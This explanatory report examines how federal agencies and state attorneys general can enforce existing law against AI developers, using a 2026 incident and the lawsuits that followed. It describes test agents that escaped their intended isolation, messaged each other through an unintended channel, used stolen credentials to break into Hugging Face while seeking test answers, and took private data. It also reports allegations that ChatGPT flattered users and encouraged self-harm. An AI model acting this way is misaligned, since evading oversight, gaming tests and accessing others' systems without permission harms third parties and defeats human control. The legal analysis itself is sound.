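# Federal or state: who should regulate AI developers in the United States, and how state attorneys general enforce the law against them

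## Who can act when an AI developer breaks the law?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models, as distinct from one that only uses them. In the United States, AI developers answer to both the federal government, which enforces the laws Congress passes, and the states, which enforce their own. A state often does this through its attorney general, who is its chief legal officer. In 2026, the states took most of the action. An incident that July involved authorities at both levels and illustrates who they are and what each can do.

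### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions on computers without a person directing each step. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities, and it intended the test environment to be isolated. But agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York-based company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in and said the agents had been looking for the answers to the test.

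OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* dates the start of the trouble to May 12, when an agent in training left a note for other agents through a channel that OpenAI had not meant for messages. In late May an internal team noticed both an agent exchanging messages this way and internet access that the rules did not allow. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the wider problem, and testing resumed. By July 11 agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and they later obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and said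 that no human had directed the agents' actions.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks beforehand and misled the public with assurances of strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California would have to prove all of this in court.

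OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and said it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed similar incidents in which their models had broken into outside organizations (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). These incidents make OpenAI's case less unusual, but they do not settle whether OpenAI took enough care.

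The two accounts largely overlap, since OpenAI disclosed the reduced safeguards and the sighting in May. They differ on how the company learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, it found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published timeline, the company's own alert came first, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. The order matters in a deception case because one of the promises at issue is that OpenAI watched its tests closely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released," whereas OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

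State officials made the first public moves. By August 3, fifteen Republican attorneys general had warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California opened its investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's Department of Justice had also served a subpoena by November 2, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

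### Why both levels have authority

Congress may legislate only under a power the Constitution gives it. The most relevant one here is the power to regulate commerce among the states. It clearly covers an attack that travels over the internet from one company's computers to another's across state lines.

Unlike Congress, a state does not need the Constitution to grant it specific powers to legislate. Each state has the police power, a general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its people. It can forbid fraud, theft or dangerous business conduct as long as it stays within the limits the Constitution sets. That is why a state attorney general can act against an AI developer under statutes that never mention AI.

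Several states may have grounds to act on the same event. OpenAI is based in California and Hugging Face in New York. Alabama's link is presumably the OpenAI customers who live there.

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Only an actual federal law can displace a state law, and the existence of a federal law on the same subject is often not enough. Both levels of government forbid hacking and deceptive business practices, so a company can break both federal and state law with a single act. The federal government and a state can even prosecute the same conduct one after the other, because the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offense treats them as separate sovereigns.

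### Regulating and enforcing

Regulating means setting rules in advance. A legislature or an agency might require a developer to test dangerous models only on computers with no route to the internet, for example. Enforcing means acting after someone appears to have broken an existing rule. Todd Blanche, the US Attorney General, made this distinction when he said that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI. Tucker reports that he added, "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that." Duball describes the safety framework that President Trump laid out in 2026 as self-regulatory.

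Even an AI developer that faces few AI-specific rules is subject to general laws, such as those against fraud and hacking. Enforcing these laws does not require a new statute, but it usually happens after the harm, and old laws may fit the new facts badly. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) found wide agreement among members of Congress, former federal officials and cybersecurity attorneys that someone should hold the companies accountable, but very little agreement on which law would do so.

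Enforcement can resemble regulation when a court grants a remedy. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates. Such an order would govern OpenAI's future tests much as a safety regulation would, but it would bind only OpenAI.

### Civil and criminal cases

In a civil case, the government asks a court for an order or money. The order is usually an injunction, which tells the company to do something or stop doing something. The money may be a civil penalty, which the company pays to the state for breaking the law, or it may go back to the people who lost it. The government generally has to show only that its version of events is more likely true than not.

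A criminal case begins when a prosecutor charges a person or a company with a crime. The prosecutor must prove the charge beyond a reasonable doubt. For most crimes, this includes proving criminal intent, a state of mind such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. A court can send a convicted person to prison, and it can fine a convicted company or put it under supervision.

The Hugging Face incident fits civil law more easily than criminal law. The agents acted without instructions to attack anyone, and the main federal hacking statute covers people who knowingly access a computer without authorization. Some legal experts therefore expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, Tucker reported. Jack Nelson, a security chief and deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the example of a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage. The owner may not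 intend what the tiger does, but he knew what it could do and is responsible for the missing lock. Under that reasoning, which suits civil law better, the questions are what OpenAI knew, what it understood about the danger and what precautions it took. A state can pursue these questions without proving that anyone at the company wanted a break-in, which probably helps explain why California and Alabama both turned to civil law.

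Plaintiffs outside government can also bring civil cases. By the end of September, OpenAI already faced a separate suit that asked a court to stop its agents from hacking again, and the company called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

### The federal authorities

The Department of Justice prosecutes federal crimes and represents the federal government in civil cases. The FBI, part of the department, gathers evidence, and the department's prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. As of September 24, the FBI had not announced any investigation into the AI hacks. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested at a congressional hearing that month that the bureau would pursue people who build models intending to commit a crime. That standard would not cover a test that went wrong.

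The department can do more than Patel's remarks imply. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that it has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents," and that it would have discretion over whether to make an example of one. The lack of any announced federal case is therefore weak evidence about what federal law allows. The department may have chosen not to pursue a case, or it may have an investigation that it has not made public.

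The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, works through civil law and cannot bring criminal charges itself. Its central statute forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and some experts who spoke to Johnson thought the agency could treat an unauthorized hack by an AI agent as such a practice. The Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers but declined to say more.

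Congress can also investigate, though it cannot charge or fine anyone. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded that OpenAI hand over internal communications and technical records by October 1. He also asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

### The state authorities

State attorneys general do not work for the US Attorney General. The president chooses the US Attorney General, with the Senate's approval, and can dismiss them. In most states the voters elect the attorney general; in the rest the governor, the legislature or the state's highest court appoints one. An elected attorney general can bring a case that the federal government does not want brought, and doing so may help them win votes. Party has not reliably predicted who would act in this incident, since the 15 officials who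 wrote to Altman were Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat.

Much of an attorney general's work against companies is civil. It often starts with an investigative subpoena (called a civil investigative demand in some states), a demand for documents or testimony that the office can issue before it sues. A subpoena does not guarantee full answers. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

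Attorneys general have different criminal powers in different states. Delaware's runs the office that prosecutes crime throughout the state, Connecticut's has essentially no criminal role, and California's can step in when local prosecutors are not adequately enforcing the law. In most states, local district attorneys prosecute the bulk of criminal cases. Voters usually elect them by county or district, and they go by other titles in some places. Some also have civil powers. A California district attorney, for example, can sue a business under the same unfair competition statute that Bonta invokes against OpenAI.

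State police investigate crimes and make arrests, but a district attorney or, where state law allows it, the attorney general decides whether to bring charges. A governor therefore could not use the state police to prosecute an AI developer.

The table sets out the usual position; the details vary by state and by statute.

| Authority | Law it uses | Remedy it can win |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Federal criminal law, including the hacking statute; some federal civil statutes | Fines, prison for individuals, restitution; injunctions and penalties in civil cases |
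| FBI | Federal criminal law, as investigator | None of its own; it supplies evidence to federal prosecutors |
| Federal Trade Commission | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Orders to change conduct; money in some cases |
| State attorney general | State consumer protection and public nuisance law; criminal law in some states | Injunctions, civil penalties, money for consumers; criminal sentences where the office can prosecute |
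| Local district attorney | State criminal law; consumer protection law in some states | Fines, prison for individuals, restitution; injunctions and civil penalties in some states |
| State police | State criminal law, as investigator | None of its own; it supplies evidence to state and local prosecutors |

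## What can federal agencies do under existing law?

The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for federal agencies because it appears to have been an accident. To win a hacking conviction, federal prosecutors would have to prove that someone intended the break-in. The FTC does not need to prove intent, but it often cannot make a company pay for a first violation.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

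The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, is the main federal hacking law. Of its offenses, the one that best fits the Hugging Face facts is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or beyond the access one has, and obtaining information as a result. The law protects practically every computer that connects to the internet. A first offense can be a misdemeanor, with up to a year in prison, but it becomes a felony, with up to five years, if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or took information worth more than $5,000.

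Prosecutors could probably prove access, because OpenAI has said that its agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data. Software cannot be a defendant, so the government would have to attribute the access to OpenAI or someone who worked there. Human hackers also work through software, and American law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

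It also looks clear that OpenAI's agents lacked authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either may enter a system, or part of it, or may not. Hugging Face lets the public download models, but it had not let the agents run code on its servers. Tucker reported that they got in with stolen credentials, which do not give the user the owner's permission.

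Intent is much harder to prove. Under a Justice Department policy that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must show that the accused knew, when the access happened, why it was unauthorized. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company did not connect its agents to the break-in until at least nine days after the break-in began. A team had noticed in late May that agents had forbidden internet access, but it may not have known that they would use that access to enter another company's servers.

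Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks the published record is damning anyway. He told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. He is right about employees, because a company is generally liable under federal law for a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's intent would therefore count as OpenAI's. But no established rule treats a program's goals as the intent of the company that runs it. Ohm's substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds human intent, which the actual case seems to lack.

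Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today." He also doubted that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. A rule broad enough to cover a runaway agent might also cover a badly written program that accidentally enters a closed system, and most people would not call its programmer a hacker.

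Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI governance attorney at Rimon Law, argues that repeated incidents change companies' legal position. The first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could say it did not know they could do that, he told Johnson, but after a second, third or fourth incident, companies can no longer say so.

This argument has some force, but a developer that knows its agents can break in may not know that they are doing so. Federal criminal law usually treats people as knowing that their conduct will have a result only if they are practically certain of it. A prosecutor could also try to prove willful blindness, which means that the defendant believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that reran a test after several break-ins without fixing its flaws, and switched off the monitoring that would have revealed another,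 could face a serious risk of criminal liability.

Kajunju's argument is weaker for the July break-in because the other companies' disclosures came after it. California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times would help a prosecutor only if those episodes had warned the company that its agents would attack outsiders. On the public facts, Bailey has the better reading of the statute. Internal messages could change that, and a federal grand jury could demand them.

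The CFAA makes it a crime to recklessly damage a computer, but only if the person first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorization, so proving recklessness would not remove the need to prove intent. Hugging Face could itself sue under the CFAA if it lost at least $5,000 within a year, but it would face the same dispute over intent. Congress also barred CFAA suits over the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not sue under the law simply by claiming that OpenAI built its agents carelessly.

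### The Justice Department and the FBI

The law does not require the FBI to focus as narrowly as Director Kash Patel does, on people who build models in order to commit crimes. Tucker reported that Patel presented this focus to Senator Hawley as a matter of resources. It does not bind prosecutors. Patel's reason was that the government should not punish people who lawfully create something that a criminal then alters and spreads. That is a sensible reason not to prosecute a developer for what outsiders do with its model, but it has little bearing on the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI was running the agents itself.

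Attorney General Todd Blanche's position was that the Justice Department would investigate crimes but had no plans to regulate AI. This leaves more room for a case against a developer. On November 5 the department announced the Super Intelligence Task Force to carry out his position. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the task force, which will set priorities and write rules for prosecuting AI crimes.

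*Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the task force coordinates both civil and criminal enforcement. The task force is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has taken over the unit that challenges state AI laws in federal court, so the same officials now oversee both federal AI misuse cases and federal cases against the states.

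The department said the task force would target foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or firms that use AI for fraud. These targets mostly misuse AI, so a developer that lost control of its own test does not fit the list well. When the Department of Justice (2026) announced new guidance from the task force on December 3, it promised to keep "investigating and prosecuting SI misconduct" but named no case that the task force had opened, though there could be a confidential investigation.

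The Department of Justice's guidance on corporate use of AI covers AI developers and tells prosecutors how to judge a company's compliance program, meaning the staff, rules and checks it uses to avoid breaking the law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance created no new legal obligations. The department also wrote that unplanned AI behavior does not create criminal liability by itself. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness, which makes a case against OpenAI look less likely unless new evidence emerges.

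A company's precautions can still affect whether prosecutors charge it, though telling an AI system to follow the law is not enough. Prosecutors may ask what the system had permission to do, which tools the company used to track risks, and how managers learned of incidents and responded. They can give the company credit for a serious compliance program even if it failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company caught the problem in time to fix it and reported it.

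OpenAI's record under these criteria is mixed, since it disclosed its role promptly but had resumed testing after earlier warning signs. That record would matter only if prosecutors first found a crime to charge, because a weak compliance program is not itself a crime.

If the department did find one, it could greatly change how a developer works. Companies often settle federal criminal cases through deferred prosecution agreements. The department files a charge and agrees to drop it after a few years if the company meets certain conditions, such as changing its practices and accepting an outside monitor. OpenAI could, for example, agree to test cyberattack models only on sealed computers, which no federal rule requires today.

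The department could also use laws that do not depend on hacking. It could charge wire fraud if executives knowingly lied about a model's safety to get customers' or investors' money. Under the False Claims Act, it could sue a developer that knowingly made false claims to get paid under a federal contract and seek three times the government's losses. Both laws would let the department focus on what people at the company said and knew, which is easier to prove than what they intended an AI agent to do.

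### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC may have the legal authority best suited to regulating AI developers of any federal agency. Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a business practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The FTC can prove either without showing that the company meant harm.

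A deception case would depend on what the developer told the public. If it falsely said that it tested dangerous models in isolation and under constant watch, the FTC could call that statement deceptive. The FTC would still have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, and many people who choose a chatbot probably give little thought to how the company tests unreleased models. The FTC could more easily base a case on false claims about the safety of the chatbot itself.

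The FTC's authority over deceptive claims can make voluntary commitments enforceable. On September 29, leading technology executives signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The accord calls for rigorous internal controls. The FTC could not sue a company merely for breaking the accord, but it could sue one that falsely told customers it was following the accord.

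An unfairness case would focus on the testing itself. The FTC could cite *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which a federal appeals court let it sue a hotel company over weak computer security after hackers stole guests' payment details. In the Hugging Face incident, though, the victims were not OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face could not easily have avoided the attack, but it is a business, and OpenAI could argue that a law about injury to consumers does not cover Hugging Face's losses. The FTC would have a stronger case if it could show that the stolen data had harmed Hugging Face's users.

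The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay. It usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. For decades it got around this by asking federal courts to make companies repay what they had taken from consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the FTC had relied on allowed injunctions but not repayment. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay about $1.27 billion.

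The FTC can still get money by slower or narrower routes. It can win an order in its own administrative process and then ask a court for repayment, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can seek repayment or penalties when a company breaks a specific FTC rule, such as the one protecting children's data online. Once a developer is under an FTC order, the agency can also seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order, which gives it much more power over repeat offenders.

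Injunctions have limits too. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required "reasonable" data security without saying what that meant. An order telling an AI developer to test its models safely could fail for the same reason, so the FTC would have to specify which practices to require or forbid. To get an injunction directly from a federal court, the FTC must also have reason to believe that the company is breaking the law or is about to, and OpenAI could answer that it has already fixed its safeguards.

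The FTC has, however, made companies delete AI models. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with photos from users it had allegedly misled. The remedy made sense because the company had allegedly misused the data that went into the algorithms. It would be harder to justify for a model that a company built lawfully but tested badly.

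In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. Companion chatbots imitate a friend or a romantic partner. The agency used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. These studies often end in a public report, but the FTC can also use what it learns to start a case.

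The FTC's 2026 investigation is closer to enforcement. It began in the summer, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation started before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in was not its original cause. The investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and published an independent report on the break-in.

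The FTC sent the subpoenas on October 14. According to a person familiar with the matter, each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands may produce evidence that outsiders have not seen. Hawley complained that the auditors of the Hugging Face incident had "limited visibility" into what happened, Kapko reported. If a company refuses the FTC's demands, the agency can ask a court to enforce them. The steps made public so far only gather evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

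### What federal agencies cannot require

Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to require approval before a developer releases an AI model, and agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. The Food and Drug Administration can require approval for some AI software because Congress put it in charge of medical devices. That authority depends on the software's medical purpose and does not extend to general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

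The president can use executive orders to direct federal agencies and decide what the government buys, but he generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, to order developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. The order did not require them to seek approval, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

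Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026 without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Curi reported that within a week, the group had announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. The group called this a mandate, but it would need a legal basis to punish a company that ignored the order. Without one, its leverage would come mainly from federal contracts and from the agencies whose leaders belong to the group. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson is a co-chair.

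The Commerce Department can require licenses to export sensitive technology. In January 2025 it issued a rule applying this power to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Export controls can keep a developer from sending a model abroad, but they do not give the department general authority over whether Americans can use it.

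Ferguson has agreed with other officials that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, Curi reported. The FTC could ask a court to stop a developer from releasing a model in a way that would break consumer protection law, but it would have to find out in time and persuade a judge. Under an approval system, the developer would instead have to show that the model was safe enough before releasing it.

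## How do attorneys general use consumer protection law against AI developers?

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection laws similar to the FTC's. Most attorneys general can collect civil penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot. On October 14, 2026, eight states used these laws to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT.

### What a state has to prove

Every state has a consumer protection statute, and many use roughly the FTC's test for deception, under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company can deceive people by leaving out an important fact as well as by stating a false one. In February, for example, Iowa sued General Motors and a subsidiary under its Consumer Fraud Act. According to Orrick's *Iowa attorney general files lawsuit against automaker* (2026), the state accuses them of collecting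 and selling data on people's driving without their knowledge.

Iowa uses the same act against OpenAI. The act covers practices that tend to mislead a substantial number of consumers, even if no one was misled or lost money. To get an injunction or refunds, the attorney general usually does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive people or knew its claim was false. But she does have to prove some intent if she alleges that the company concealed a fact.

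Other states sometimes require proof of what the company knew or should have known. Arizona can collect a civil penalty only for a willful violation, meaning the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law. Arkansas forbids knowingly making false claims about a product's characteristics, and also has a broader ban on deceptive practices. Evidence of what a company knew is useful even where the state can win without it, because judges often consider bad faith when they set a penalty.

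A state's deception case can be much easier to prove than a private lawsuit over the same events. Parents who sue OpenAI over a child's suicide generally have to show that ChatGPT helped cause the death, while a state only has to show that OpenAI's claims about safety were misleading.

A practice can be unfair even if it involves no misleading claim. Iowa's test for unfairness is close to the FTC's, which weighs unavoidable injury to consumers against a practice's benefits. A developer could therefore warn users that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm and still be liable for offering it to children. Some states have no general ban on unfair practices. Kansas instead bans "unconscionable" practices, a standard that depends more on whether a company took advantage of its customers.

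An unfairness case may depend on how the court describes the practice. OpenAI has a strong defense if the court weighs the benefits and harms of ChatGPT as a whole, since a very large number of people find it useful, but the benefits are much smaller if the practice is letting children use it without checking their ages. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, criticized OpenAI CEO Sam Altman for saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Altman's argument would help OpenAI in court only if the company could not provide those benefits without causing the harms.

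### From a complaint to a settlement or judgment

An attorney general usually learns of a problem from consumer complaints, news reports or private lawsuits. The office may then send the company a warning or an investigative subpoena. It does not have to prove wrongdoing to issue a subpoena, but the company can ask a court to narrow or cancel one that demands too much. After reading the documents and questioning witnesses, the office can drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or sue.

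If the state sues, the company normally asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange evidence and prepare for trial. Most cases settle before a verdict. In a typical settlement, the company denies wrongdoing but agrees to change its practices and sometimes to pay. A court can usually enforce those promises.

Texas reached an early consumer protection settlement with an AI company in September 2024, without a lawsuit. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sold hospitals software that summarized patients' records. It had advertised that the software made severe errors in fewer than one in 100,000 cases. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated any such figures and to tell customers about the product's known risks. Texas could use its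 ordinary deceptive practices law because Pieces had made a specific claim that investigators could test.

The states took longer to take OpenAI to court. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned a dozen companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). A second bipartisan letter that December demanded better quality control and stronger protection for vulnerable users (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025)). The letters imposed no legal duties, but they make it harder for the companies to claim later that they did not know of the danger.

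On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the lawyer's newsletter theinnovationattorney, connects the subpoena to a February 2025 analysis by the national association of attorneys general, which identified consumer protection, children's privacy and data protection laws as the main ways to apply existing state law to AI.

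In a multistate action like this one, attorneys general run an investigation or a set of lawsuits together. They can share the work, and the company can answer one set of questions instead of 42. Each attorney general still decides whether and when to sue. Florida had already sued OpenAI on June 1.

After the Hugging Face break-in, some states also began asking about OpenAI's tests. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the 15 states that wrote to OpenAI on August 3, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI that month but was not among the eight states that sued in October. It may find it hard to connect a flawed internal test to consumers unless OpenAI made misleading statements to them about its testing.

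Iowa hired a private law firm before it sued. In *Retention of Special Counsel*, Attorney General Bird's office asked for permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The office recommended a contingent fee, so the firm would be paid only if the state recovered money.

### The eight suits against OpenAI

The eight states coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). But each state filed separately under its own laws. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

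| State | Court | Laws or claims |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | Consumer protection law; alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act |
| Idaho | Ada County District Court | Consumer protection law; alleges harm to the public from AI agents as well as from ChatGPT |
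| Iowa | Polk County District Court | Consumer Fraud Act; includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of agents |
| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | Consumer Protection Act |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Consumer protection law and state privacy law |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act |
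| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | Consumer protection laws |

The states mainly argue that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports Nebraska's claim that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT "puts safety first." The states also say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users depend on it by flattering them and imitating human emotion. That allegation could support an unfairness claim even without a false statement about safety.

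Arkansas, for example, accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while knowing about serious risks (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). As evidence, the state alleges that ChatGPT urged some users to harm or kill themselves, reinforced other users' delusions, gave unsound medical advice and assisted people who were planning violent acts.

OpenAI could respond that no reasonable person takes "safe" to mean that nothing will go wrong. Courts often excuse vague praise because consumers do not rely on it. This defense is weaker when a promise is specific. Florida's complaint, for example, cites advertisements telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A court can check whether those protections existed and stayed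 on.

Arkansas also alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers. The state cites the same dangerous conversations and says that OpenAI collected children's data without properly checking their ages and kept it too long. The age checks matter because protections for teenagers do little for a 14-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult. The allegation about teenagers is probably the stronger part of Arkansas's case, since parents are likely to care whether ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers and the state can check OpenAI's claim against the company's records.

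Arkansas's complaint also covers the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests, including those that broke into Hugging Face. The states argue more generally that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The break-in is good evidence that OpenAI lost control of a test, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT was unsafe, because OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype. Iowa may have avoided some of this difficulty by putting its complaint about agent testing in a separate count.

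Across the eight suits, the states also use OpenAI's broader promises against it. Bernard and Hendrix report that these include a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not keep. A court could check fairly easily whether OpenAI kept that pledge, but the states may struggle to show that it affected anyone's decision to use ChatGPT. Idaho's suit goes further than most consumer cases by blaming OpenAI's conduct for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse." A judge could rule for Idaho on the claims about ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether that threat exists.

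OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups into ChatGPT. In August, it introduced a version for teenagers with parental controls and stronger safeguards. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, OpenAI says ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and older, and users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission. The company also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

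These averages provide little information about the teenagers who use ChatGPT most or talk to it in a crisis. The August changes are a better defense, at least against an injunction, because a court has less reason to order a company to fix something it has already fixed. According to Fortune, all of the states' allegations may concern events before those changes. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Even if the protections work, OpenAI could still owe penalties for earlier misleading claims.

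OpenAI also acknowledged that "no system can be perfect" and said it wanted states to support rules for the whole industry rather than for one company (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The call for industry-wide rules is a reasonable argument for new legislation but not a defense to a deception claim, because each company is responsible for its own advertising. To block some of the claims, OpenAI may also invoke free speech protections or Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many claims over users' content.

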